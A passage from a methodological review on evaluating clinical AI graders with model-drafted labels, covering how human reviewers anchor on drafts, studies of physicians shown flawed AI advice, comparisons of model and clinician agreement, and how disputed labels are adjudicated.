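| 98 | 93.7 | 98.6 | 49 |

More accurate draft labels are harder to improve because reviewers have more correct labels to change by mistake and fewer wrong ones to fix. The table probably understates this problem because it holds c constant, while the few errors a strong model makes are likely to be subtle ones that reviewers miss.

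Weak review also inflates the observed accuracy of the model that drafted the labels. If that model is later tested as a grader and repeats its earlier answers exactly, its observed accuracy equals the share of labels the reviewer left unchanged. That share is 92.4% after the weak review and 91.1% after the careful one, although the model's true accuracy is 90% in both cases.

### Higher scores against reviewed labels

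In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much reviewed labels can raise a model's score. They hired 410 online workers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main task was to mark which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in each of 200 excerpts from group conversations about COVID-19 in New York.

A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. One saw them as a plain list, another as a list labelled as coming from AI, and the third as answers already highlighted on the form. In each group, five people annotated each excerpt, and a theme became a reference label if at least three of them chose it.

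The study scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when another group was shown its suggestions.

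The increase was largest for themes on which GPT-4 and the control group had disagreed most. F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for a theme about health education, but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. The control group found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, and the group that saw GPT-4's list found 19.

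Reviewing was no faster than labelling from scratch. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so the higher confidence doesn't seem to reflect better understanding.

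Unassisted workers agreed with one another only weakly to moderately, so the control group's labels were not a gold standard either, and the whole rise of 0.32 should not be treated as error. With 20 themes to remember, people probably overlooked some that applied, and a suggestion may have reminded them. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels of people who saw Llama's suggestions could help separate reminding from anchoring. If suggestions mainly help people notice themes that apply, GPT-4 should do nearly as well against those labels as against the labels of people who saw its own suggestions.

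The study shows clearly that agreement among reviewers is poor evidence that the labels are correct once they have all seen the same draft. Without suggestions, all five annotators chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had applied. With those labels already highlighted, all five chose 38%. They may have agreed only because the highlighted answer was plausible enough to accept. In the extreme case, reviewers who never change anything in a shared draft have a kappa of 1 with one another, however bad the draft is.

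### The errors that reviewers miss

The conversation themes had no settled right answers, so that experiment couldn't measure undercorrection or overcorrection. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) could measure both because it used an objective task with planted errors. Its 2,784 participants, also online workers, saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants judged whether it was correct. Experts had already established the right values. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong value.

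| Planted error | Participants who caught it (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82 |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | about 77 |
| Number that broke the written rules for what counts | 31 |

Participants could find a mismatch between two numbers, but most didn't notice when a number in the table didn't qualify under the rules, even though the rules were on the screen throughout. One of the correct values was also hard to recognise without knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it; the rest overcorrected. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't separate mistakes caused by anchoring from those caused by not understanding emissions accounting.

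In clinical grading, a draft that passes a student on allergies when the transcript never mentions them is like a mistyped number. Passing a student for asking about "habits" when the criterion requires a question about smoking is more like a broken rule, the kind of error reviewers are worst at catching. Such errors may be quite common in the French study, where the strictness of the instructions affected many of GPT-4o's labels.

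Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. If each of five reviewers independently has an 82% chance of catching an error, a majority vote catches it 96% of the time. If each has a 31% chance, the majority catches it only 18% of the time, less often than one reviewer alone.

Beck and colleagues also varied the working conditions. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong.

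The extra work of entering a correction may be useful when most drafts are right. If 90% are right, a one-point drop in the percentage of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly change offsets a nine-point rise in the percentage of wrong drafts they miss. Requiring reviewers to quote the transcript line that justifies a change could therefore improve the labels overall while reducing the number of errors caught.

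Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Some participants had answered a survey on AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, so making reviewers more sceptical might not have the same effect.

### Pre-annotation of clinical text

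Research on clinical text has often been more encouraging. Long before language models, teams used software to mark drug names or patients' names in documents before human annotators worked on them, a practice called pre-annotation. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, tested it while building a gold standard from 1,400 clinical trial announcements. Later authors cite the study as evidence that pre-annotation saves time. But Beck and colleagues point out that it is one of the studies that judged quality by agreement between annotators, which can be high because everyone started from the same draft.

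*The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of marking names, dates and other identifying details in 2,100 Australian pathology reports. Two annotators with postgraduate medical qualifications used each method on 700 reports. Quality here is the average F1 score between each annotator's labels and the final ones.

| Method | Total hours | Quality |
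|---|---|---|
| Both annotators work separately | 55.2 | 0.966 |
| One annotates, the other reviews | 37.4 | 0.978 |
| Software annotates, both review separately | 27.75 | 0.971 |

Pre-annotation took half as long as separate work, with no statistically significant difference in quality. The team still recommends having one person annotate and another review, which scored significantly higher than pre-annotation.

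The time saving is convincing, although it leaves out the work of adapting the software to Australian names and places. The annotators spent 9.75 hours working together under each of those two methods, so the whole saving came from their separate work, which fell from about 45 hours to 18. The quality figures are less convincing. The same two annotators produced the final labels by combining their own versions and discussing the conflicts, so a name that the software and both reviewers missed would also be missing from the final labels and would not lower any score. Similarly, the reviewer's version in serial review scored 0.9999 against the final labels because there was little left to settle once the reviewer had finished.

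*Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* (Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues, 2016) is an older and much smaller study, but it had better reference labels. It asked people to find descriptions of drug interactions in the official information for medicines. Two experts had agreed on the reference labels in an earlier project, so the suggestions couldn't affect them. One expert and three students completed four rounds in the same order, with different texts in each. The table gives their F1 scores.

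| Round | Expert | Students (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Drug names marked | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Drug names and interactions marked | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| No suggestions again | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Performance was worst with full pre-annotation because the participants left out real interactions. The software had missed 109 of the 151 real interactions, and the expert added only 50 of those. The expert also dropped 23 of the 42 interactions that the software had found correctly, an overcorrection rate of 55%. The students dropped 11 to 13. The expert accepted none of the software's 93 false interactions, and the students accepted only five to seven each.

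This study is too small to show that pre-annotation harms experts in general. Scores were still low in the last round, after the suggestions were removed, so tiredness or harder texts may explain part of the drop. The software was also poor, with an F1 of 0.41 in the third round, and participants complained about deleting its mistakes. A current language model would produce much better drafts. The study is still a useful warning that a draft can lead reviewers to focus on the marked text and neglect the rest.

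Together, the clinical studies support using pre-annotation to find names and dates, where the right answer is usually obvious once someone looks. They are weaker evidence for using it on labels that require judging whether a student's question was good enough.

### Physicians shown wrong advice

Randomised trials have tested whether medical training protects people from a model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

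Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger still.

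The trial had no unaided group, so some of the gap may come from the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below the level the professionals achieved without help, which suggests that bad advice does cause harm.

An experiment with radiologists is closer to reviewing labels, since each reader saw a proposed category before choosing one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The suggested ratings supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column below applies the review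 formula to those 40.

| Readers' experience | Correct when suggestion was right (%) | Correct when suggestion was wrong (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time. By this estimate, the most experienced radiologists improved on them by about one percentage point, and the others made them worse. Experience more than doubled the share of errors they caught, but even the best group missed over half. A 30% error rate on mammograms would be unusually high, and the scale has several categories, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to pass/fail labels. The commentary *Black Box Warning* (2023) reports an older study in which clinicians did better. They reviewed heart tracings that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat,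 and accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026). A clinician who reviews a strong model's labels could therefore make them less accurate by overcorrecting, even if the clinician isn't anchored to them.

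### Authors as reviewers

Most silver labels are reviewed by a study's own authors, and none of these experiments tested them. Authors have some clear advantages over online workers. They often wrote the rules, so they should be much better at spotting a draft label that breaks them. They also care about the dataset and can take as long as they need over a difficult item. For a criterion such as "asks about allergies", a careful author might well match the reviewer in the formula, who catches 80% of errors and makes 1% of correct labels wrong.

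Other differences are less favourable. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who tend to have positive views of AI, may undercorrect when they evaluate AI systems. An author may also have chosen the labelling model because its first outputs looked good, and may hope that the grader does well. Huang and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's drafts of the French labels without a medical expert, so their catch rate could plausibly be high for missing questions and low for clinical adequacy.

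Clinicians should do better on clinical adequacy, but the mammogram experiment suggests that expertise only partly protects against anchoring. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. A junior doctor reviewing drafts in an unfamiliar specialty is probably helped more than a specialist by correct drafts, but also misled more by wrong ones.

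The problem may be smaller for simple labels than the physician trials suggest. Diagnosing a patient from a written case is harder than checking whether a transcript contains a question, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. So it seems reasonable to trust reviewed labels more when a reviewer can point to the exact words that determine the label.

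### Keeping the reviewer's judgment independent

The most direct protection is to have people label an item before they see the model's answer. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, did this for a dataset at the language-learning company Duolingo, partly in response to Schroeder and colleagues. The task was to decide what short sentences in 11 languages imply about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent. One trained annotator per language labelled the sentences without model suggestions. A senior expert then checked a random sample, along with selected items on which a model disagreed with the annotator. The expert's decision was final, but the annotator's label stood if an item remained ambiguous.

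The random checks can catch errors that the annotator and the model share. The design still has some model influence, because GPT-4o had helped identify the patterns that experts turned into the labelling rules. The team didn't measure how much anchoring the design avoided.

Ten years earlier, the participants in the drug interaction study had also proposed seeing the software's suggestions only after finishing a text, to check for anything they had missed.

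It is less clear that this order produces more accurate answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases and consulted a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. Scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the clinician first, but the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points or more. The AI's advice was mostly good, so the trial provides little evidence about how well clinicians resist bad advice. But when clinicians answered first, the researchers could see what the AI had changed, which is impossible in a study that records only the reviewed label. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

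The same trial found anchoring in the opposite direction. When the clinician went first, the AI received the clinician's answers, and its own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, that figure was 3%. A model used as a second check on human labels shouldn't be given those labels either.

Labelling before seeing the drafts loses most of the time they were meant to save. In the pathology study, separate annotation took nearly five minutes per report, while reviewing the software's output took less than two and a half. A faster option is to hide the drafts for a random part of the dataset. If a grader scores 92% on items whose reviewers saw a draft and 84% on items whose reviewers didn't, anchoring has probably inflated the first figure. With 200 items in each part, the margin of error on the difference is roughly six or seven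 points, so this check could detect an effect as large as the one with GPT-4's themes, but not a small one.

Planting known errors among the drafts lets an evaluator estimate the catch rate, c. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading them throughout the task, which could also show whether attention fades. With 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones. An evaluator who flips a few obvious labels may measure a catch rate near the 82% for mistyped numbers when the relevant figure is closer to 31%. Estimating overcorrection requires many more labels, all known to be right. Even if a reviewer changes none of 300 correct labels, the true overcorrection rate could be as high as 1%.

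A second reviewer is most useful when they see neither the draft nor the first reviewer's changes, because someone who only checks the first reviewer's work may anchor on it. Beck and colleagues also suggest having one group judge whether each draft is right and another correct the ones marked wrong. Reviewers then have no reason to accept a draft just to avoid fixing it.

Whatever the design, authors can easily report how many labels the review changed, but that number is hard to interpret alone. In the example of 1,000 drafts, the weak reviewer changed 76 labels and made the dataset worse, while the careful one changed 89 and made it much better. Separate counts of changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass are more informative. If nearly all the changes go one way, the reviewer may have applied a stricter or more lenient standard than the model, and clinicians would need to decide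 which standard is right.

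## Comparisons of model labels with clinicians, and of clinicians with one another

Two clinicians who label the same items independently will disagree on some of them, so even an excellent model can't match both every time. The best argument for silver labels is therefore that if a model agrees with a clinician about as often as a second clinician does, its labels should be about as useful as the second clinician's. Several recent studies report agreement between models and clinicians that is close to this level. How strongly these studies support silver labels depends on what they compared the model with and which items it got wrong.

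### Models that come close to physicians

Much of this research follows HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in May 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each of its health conversations and gave each criterion a positive or negative number of points. A model then judges whether a chatbot's reply meets each criterion. To validate that model, evaluators compare its agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. The models in these studies grade replies, but a model that judges a criterion as well as a physician could presumably draft labels for it too.

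Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 200 questions from German medical students' flashcards. They compared each physician with the majority vote of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash's marks had a kappa of 0.694 against the majority vote of all ten. Raw agreement was 87.8% for Gemini and 88.3% for the average physician. The other eight models tested as markers had kappas between 0.327 and 0.616, so the result does not generalize to language models as a whole.

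Philipp and colleagues warn that overlapping confidence intervals don't establish equivalence. Gemini's interval runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so its true score could be well below the average physician's. Agreement was also easier than it would be for most clinical text, because each answer was a word or short term and the physicians and models were all shown the flashcard's own answer while marking.

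*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a model judge on 1,285 real exchanges between 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and a chatbot that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from an operation. Two physicians independently classified each exchange into one of four categories, then settled any differences by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The judge chose the physicians' final category for 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. The chatbot handled 72.2% of the exchanges correctly according to the physicians' classifications and 71.1% according to the judge's.

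*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) reports risk grades from twelve physicians for errors in 840 medical texts written by models. On a subset that several physicians had graded, a formal test found a model trained with the paper's method statistically non-inferior to a single expert, meaning that the data ruled out a shortfall larger than a chosen margin. This is a stronger claim than overlapping intervals, but it still concerns overall performance. Across ten models, the trained versions had an average F1 of 83% for separating safe texts from unsafe ones, but 51% for choosing the right one of four risk levels.

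These results are reasonable evidence that a strong model, given clear criteria and the relevant evidence, can label routine clinical text about as well as one physician. This doesn't hold for every criterion. Collaco and colleagues cite a study of answers to community health workers' questions in which the best model judge was equivalent to humans on only 4 of 11 criteria.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

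Some studies make models look better than physicians because they measure the two against different standards. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. For 77 of them, two physicians judged whether a chatbot's reply met each criterion, and a group of authors that included physicians settled the disagreements. This process produced 997 labels. The team then tested nine grader configurations using balanced F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

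| Comparison | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Japanese criteria: one physician with the other | 0.756 |
| Japanese criteria: nine graders with the settled labels | 0.795 to 0.851 |
| Japanese criteria: each physician with the settled labels | 0.858 and 0.898 |
| English criteria: graders with individual physicians | 0.667 to 0.674 |
| English criteria: physicians with one another | 0.728 |

All nine graders scored above the physicians' 0.756, but the scores aren't directly comparable, because the graders were tested against settled labels and the physicians against each other. Settled labels should contain fewer mistakes than one physician's labels, so almost anyone would score higher against them. The physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled labels, above the best grader, but that comparison unfairly favors the physicians because their own verdicts helped determine those labels.

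Under the formula for independent errors, two physicians who are each right on 85.8% of items would agree on only 75.6%, which is the raw agreement that Hisada and colleagues report. A grader that scored 85% against perfect labels would seem far better than the physicians if that score were compared with their 75.6% agreement, although it is slightly less accurate than either of them. By the same formula, it would score about 75% against one physician's labels.

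The German study shows the same effect with real raters. The average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians and 0.709 between a physician and the majority of the other physicians. If Philipp and colleagues had compared Gemini's kappa of 0.694 with the 0.612, they would have concluded that Gemini surpassed physicians.

The English results in the table are fairer because they compare both graders and physicians with individual physicians, and there the graders did worse. If we treat balanced F1 as simple agreement and assume independent errors, the physicians were about 84% accurate and the graders about 75%, so a six-point gap in agreement would correspond to a nine-point gap in accuracy. These figures are rough because the overlap with HealthBench's English data covers only 52 cases. The choice of reference may not explain the whole contrast with the Japanese results, because the Japanese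 physicians corrected unclear criteria in the same session as they graded, which probably made the criteria easier to apply.

Agreement between clinicians is too low a ceiling for models, because a model can agree with each clinician more often than the clinicians agree with each other. Two clinicians who are each right on 90% of items, with independent errors, agree on 82%, but a perfect labeller would match each of them on 90%. A model that equals the clinicians' mutual agreement may therefore still have room to improve. Researchers sometimes do treat this agreement as a ceiling. *OmitEHR* calls it the practical ceiling for its labelling task, on the grounds that no labeller can be expected to agree with either clinician more than the clinicians agree with each other.

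### The 115 disputed sentences in OmitEHR

In OmitEHR, GPT-5-mini agreed with clinicians less often than they agreed with each other. The model labelled sentences from hospital notes according to whether the clinician-written summary of the stay stated their content directly, reflected it indirectly, or left it out. Two internal medicine clinicians independently labelled 300 of the sentences, from 15 admissions, and agreed on 81.0% of them (weighted kappa 0.647). GPT-5-mini agreed with one clinician on 70.7% (kappa 0.454) and with the other on 68.7% (kappa 0.414).

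The model and both clinicians gave the same label to 185 sentences. A third reader then labelled the other 115 in a blinded review.

| Type of dispute | Sentences | Third reader agreed with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians agreed with each other, against the model | 58 | 26 (45%) |
| Clinicians split, one agreed with the model | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Clinicians split, neither agreed with the model | 9 | 4 (44%) |
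| All disputes | 115 | 61 (53%) |

The third reader agreed with the model on 26 of these 58 sentences, even though two clinicians had independently chosen the same different label. Most evaluators would have accepted the two clinicians' label as final. The adjudicators in the REVISE trial, for example, bring in a third colleague only if the first two differ, so they would not have reviewed these sentences again.

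OmitEHR concludes that the disputed sentences are mostly borderline cases between two labels and that the model wasn't making systematic errors. This is plausible, because 33 of the 57 disagreements between the clinicians were over whether something was "left out" or "reflected indirectly". But the evidence comes from one person, whom the paper describes only as a third annotator. Someone who applied the written rules very literally might agree with the model because it did the same, even if most clinicians would disagree with it.

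The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the rule for settling disputes. Both calculations here assume that the 185 unanimous labels are right. If the third reader decides the remaining labels, GPT-5-mini was right on 246 of the 300 sentences (82%) and the average clinician on at most 81%. If a majority of the three human readers decides instead, the two clinicians' label stands on all 58 disputed sentences where they agreed with each other. Under that rule, 292 sentences have a majority label, and the model was right on 216 of them (74%), while the average clinician was right on about 92%.

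With the same labels, the model scores the same as a clinician under one rule and about 18 points lower under another. The majority rule inflates the clinicians' scores because each of them votes, and the final-say rule depends heavily on one reader. Leaving each clinician out of the vote in turn, as Philipp and colleagues did, would be fairer but requires more than three readers. Nobody rechecked the 185 unanimous sentences, so any mistake the model shared with both clinicians still counts as correct.

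The team also used the 300 sentences to compare its own system, which had learned from GPT-5-mini's labels to predict which sentences belong in a summary, with GPT-5-mini making the same prediction directly. The trained system had the higher ROC AUC on the GPT-5-mini labels (0.842 against 0.819) but the lower one on the clinicians' majority labels (0.820 against 0.857). Neither difference is statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that silver labels can change a ranking, but the reversal is what one would expect if the system had learned some of the labels' mistakes.

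The labels were nonetheless good enough to train a useful tool. In a separate review of 25 model-written summaries, two board-certified clinicians examined 250 possible omissions flagged by the trained system and 250 flagged by a pipeline that asked GPT-5-mini to judge importance directly. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the trained system's suggestions as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of the other pipeline's. The review had no decoys to test how readily the clinicians accepted suggestions, but their absence shouldn't have favoured either system much.

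### Equal agreement with different errors

Even a model that agrees with clinicians as often as they agree with one another may make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 criteria are about drug allergies. A clinician who errs at random on 5% of the criteria makes 50 mistakes, about one of them on an allergy criterion. A model could also make 50 mistakes, and so be equally accurate, but get 12 of the 20 allergy criteria wrong.

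In the study by Collaco and colleagues, the judge accepted 35 of the 357 exchanges that physicians had classified as incorrect, and rejected 50 that physicians had accepted. These errors partly cancel in the average, which is why the judge's estimate of the chatbot's success rate was so close to the physicians'. That close estimate is useful to a hospital for tracking average quality, but not for finding every unsafe reply.

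The physicians' "incorrect" category ranged from incomplete answers to answers that failed to direct a patient with emergency symptoms to urgent care. The team's published review of disagreements covers only the 50 false alarms, and in half of these the judge considered the reply incomplete or not specific enough. The team published no comparable account of how serious the 35 misses were, although misses matter more for safety. The judge and the chatbot also ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge received the guidance that the chatbot had retrieved as well as its own knowledge base. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could lead both systems to make the same errors.

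Models can also be biased in one direction. All nine graders in JHealthBench-L gave the chatbot replies lower scores than the settled labels implied, by 0.05 to 0.22 on average on a scale with a maximum of 1. If physicians' errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many items, but a consistent bias doesn't. If the labelling model and the grader are both too strict, their shared bias won't show up in the grader's observed accuracy.

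A model's labels can be as accurate as a clinician's but less useful for testing a grader. A grader that is a language model is likely to share more of the labelling model's mistakes than the clinician's, which raises its score against the model's labels.

Physicians and models also differ in how often they decline to judge an answer. Philipp and colleagues let raters decline if they lacked the expertise. The median physician declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models closest to the physicians, never declined in 19,000 judgments. The kappas leave out declined answers, so they exclude cases that a physician found too difficult to judge. A set of silver labels would include those cases without marking them as uncertain.

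### Averages over criteria and over items

Agreement on one criterion is weak evidence of agreement on another. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of four model judges with those of three experts who had formal psychiatric training. Both groups rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages from people seeking mental health support. Four of the seven criteria were cognitive (guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety) and three were affective (empathy, helpfulness and understanding).

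The model judges gave higher scores than the experts overall. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and somewhat unreliable on safety and relevance. The difference between cognitive and emotional criteria only partly explains this pattern, because safety was classed as cognitive. High overall agreement could therefore hide unreliable scores on safety, the criterion that matters most.

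Badawi and colleagues also averaged each judge's scores over the 1,000 conversations before measuring agreement, which removes most of the random error in individual ratings. If a judge's rating of a single reply is typically off by one point, and the errors are independent, its average over 1,000 replies is typically off by only 1/√1000, or about 0.03 points. High agreement on these averages is good evidence that a judge can rank the ten sources of replies. It is little evidence that the judge can rate a single reply correctly, and a reference label must be correct for each item.

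Averages can also hide a gap when the experts themselves are uncertain. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. If three of five experts choose a label, another expert with similar training should match that majority label about 60% of the time, while a coin toss would match it 50% of the time. Such items can barely distinguish an expert from someone who is guessing, so a dataset full of them will make almost any model seem close to expert level.

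One study compared three radiologists with several models on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the reference label. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists' average F1 was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66. That gap of 0.02 grew to 0.35 on the images where all five reference radiologists agreed. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 on unanimous images and 0.72 on images with a three-to-two split. The models stayed near 0.76 on both, so they beat the radiologists on the split images but trailed them by more than 0.20 on the unanimous ones.

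Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%. Unanimous items deserve more weight because their labels are the most likely to be right. In OmitEHR, GPT-5-mini matched the clinicians' label on 185 of the 243 sentences where the two agreed (76%). It matched one of them on 48 of the 57 sentences where they disagreed, but this is much less impressive because two of the three possible labels counted as a match.

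### Mistakes in the gold standard

All these comparisons treat clinicians' decisions as the standard, but clinicians make mistakes too. When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench, more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original physician-written criteria rather than from translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted eight points for sound first-aid instructions. Another awarded ten points for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mixture can't definitely cure migraines, though the statement is correct.

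Some of HealthBench's criteria contradicted each other because they combined the work of several physicians. In one conversation, a mother who is taking an antidepressant while breastfeeding asks when to take her dose to feel less groggy. A single reply could lose ten points for recommending a change in the dosing schedule without telling her to consult her psychiatrist, and gain seven for suggesting that she split or skip a dose.

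Agreement between graders and physicians can't expose such faults. A model and a physician may both correctly decide that a reply suggests skipping a dose, even though the criterion awards points for that bad advice. Someone has to examine the criterion itself to find the error. The Japanese team's reviewers did this, and the team changed the seven-point reward to a ten-point penalty.

The final labels can also depend heavily on who is on the panel. Outside the 200 shared questions, Philipp and colleagues had two physicians mark each answer, and called on a tenth physician if any answer to a question lacked a majority. The first two left 2,770 of 18,000 answers unsettled, because they disagreed or because neither gave a verdict. The extra vote settled 2,537, so one person's opinion decided about 14% of the labels there. Two physicians in the study typically agreed on 84% of answers, and probably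 on fewer of the disputed ones, so a different tenth physician would have reversed some of those decisions. For this reason, Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's label should count as one more expert opinion and not as certain truth.

### Criteria with more than one reasonable answer

A clinician may also think that two answers are both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when a form forces raters to choose one. They propose collecting a "response set" instead, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

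In the earlier example, a student asks about "habits" and learns that the patient smokes. Suppose that 40 of 100 clinicians think only "pass" is reasonable for the smoking criterion, 20 think only "fail" is reasonable, and 40 would accept either. Suppose also that two model judges each assess the same transcript 100 times.

| | Only "pass" | Only "fail" | Either | "Pass" when forced | "Fail" when forced |
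|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Judge X | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Judge Y | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Judge X's assessments of which answers are reasonable for the transcript match the clinicians' exactly. When forced to choose between two reasonable answers, however, the clinicians choose "fail" and judge X chooses "pass". Judge Y never rates both answers as reasonable, yet its forced choices match the clinicians' perfectly, so the usual validation would select judge Y. If raters instead select every reasonable answer, 80% of the clinicians include "pass", while judge X includes it in 80% of its assessments and judge Y in only 40%.

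The forced answers don't contain enough information to correct this afterwards. The share of raters who choose "pass" when forced is

θ_pass + f·θ_either,

where θ_pass is the share who think only "pass" is reasonable, θ_either is the share who would accept both, and f is the fraction of this second group who choose "pass". Many combinations of these numbers give the same result. The clinicians and judge Y both arrive at 40%, the clinicians with 40 undecided and judge Y with none. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, the response sets can be recovered from the forced choices only if the form has an option for every possible response set. For a pass/fail criterion, that means adding a third option for cases where both answers are reasonable.

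In a test of eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, forced-choice validation selected judges that performed as much as 30% worse than those selected with response sets. In a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small was the best of the eight judges by response sets but second worst by forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choice, but was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. The tasks include toxicity, factuality and relevance, so the size of the effect could be different for clinical text. The problem can arise wherever clinicians and models choose differently between labels that both seem reasonable. GPT-4o agreed with itself less when Huang and colleagues changed the strictness of its instructions, which suggests that this could easily happen in medical examinations.

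Response sets also let whoever uses the labels decide how to treat borderline cases. A medical school could pass borderline answers in a practice session and fail them in a final examination without collecting new labels. Response sets require more work from raters, though, and some might select both answers to avoid a difficult decision. If the school already has a rule, such as passing any question that brings out the answer, writing it into the criterion is simpler.

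### When adjudication finds a fact and when it sets a standard

Whether a student mentioned allergies can be checked in the transcript. If two clinicians disagree, one of them probably overlooked a line, and pointing to it resolves the disagreement. A second panel would almost certainly reach the same decision. For criteria like this, adjudicated labels are very likely to be true, and when a silver label differs from an adjudicated one, the silver label is nearly always wrong.

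Some questions have a true answer that adjudicators can't determine from the record. For example, a patient's blood pressure may have fallen because of bleeding or for another reason, and the notes may be consistent with both. Adjudicators can then only give an informed estimate. They may all agree and still be wrong, because they all read the same incomplete notes.

Clinicians can settle other disagreements only by defining a term. If they disagree about whether a question on "habits" counts as asking about smoking, rereading the transcript won't help. The panel has to adopt a convention, and another panel could reasonably adopt a different one. The distinction between "left out" and "reflected indirectly" in OmitEHR probably depends on a convention like this, as does the choice of which day's values to use in some of the MedCalc-Bench questions.

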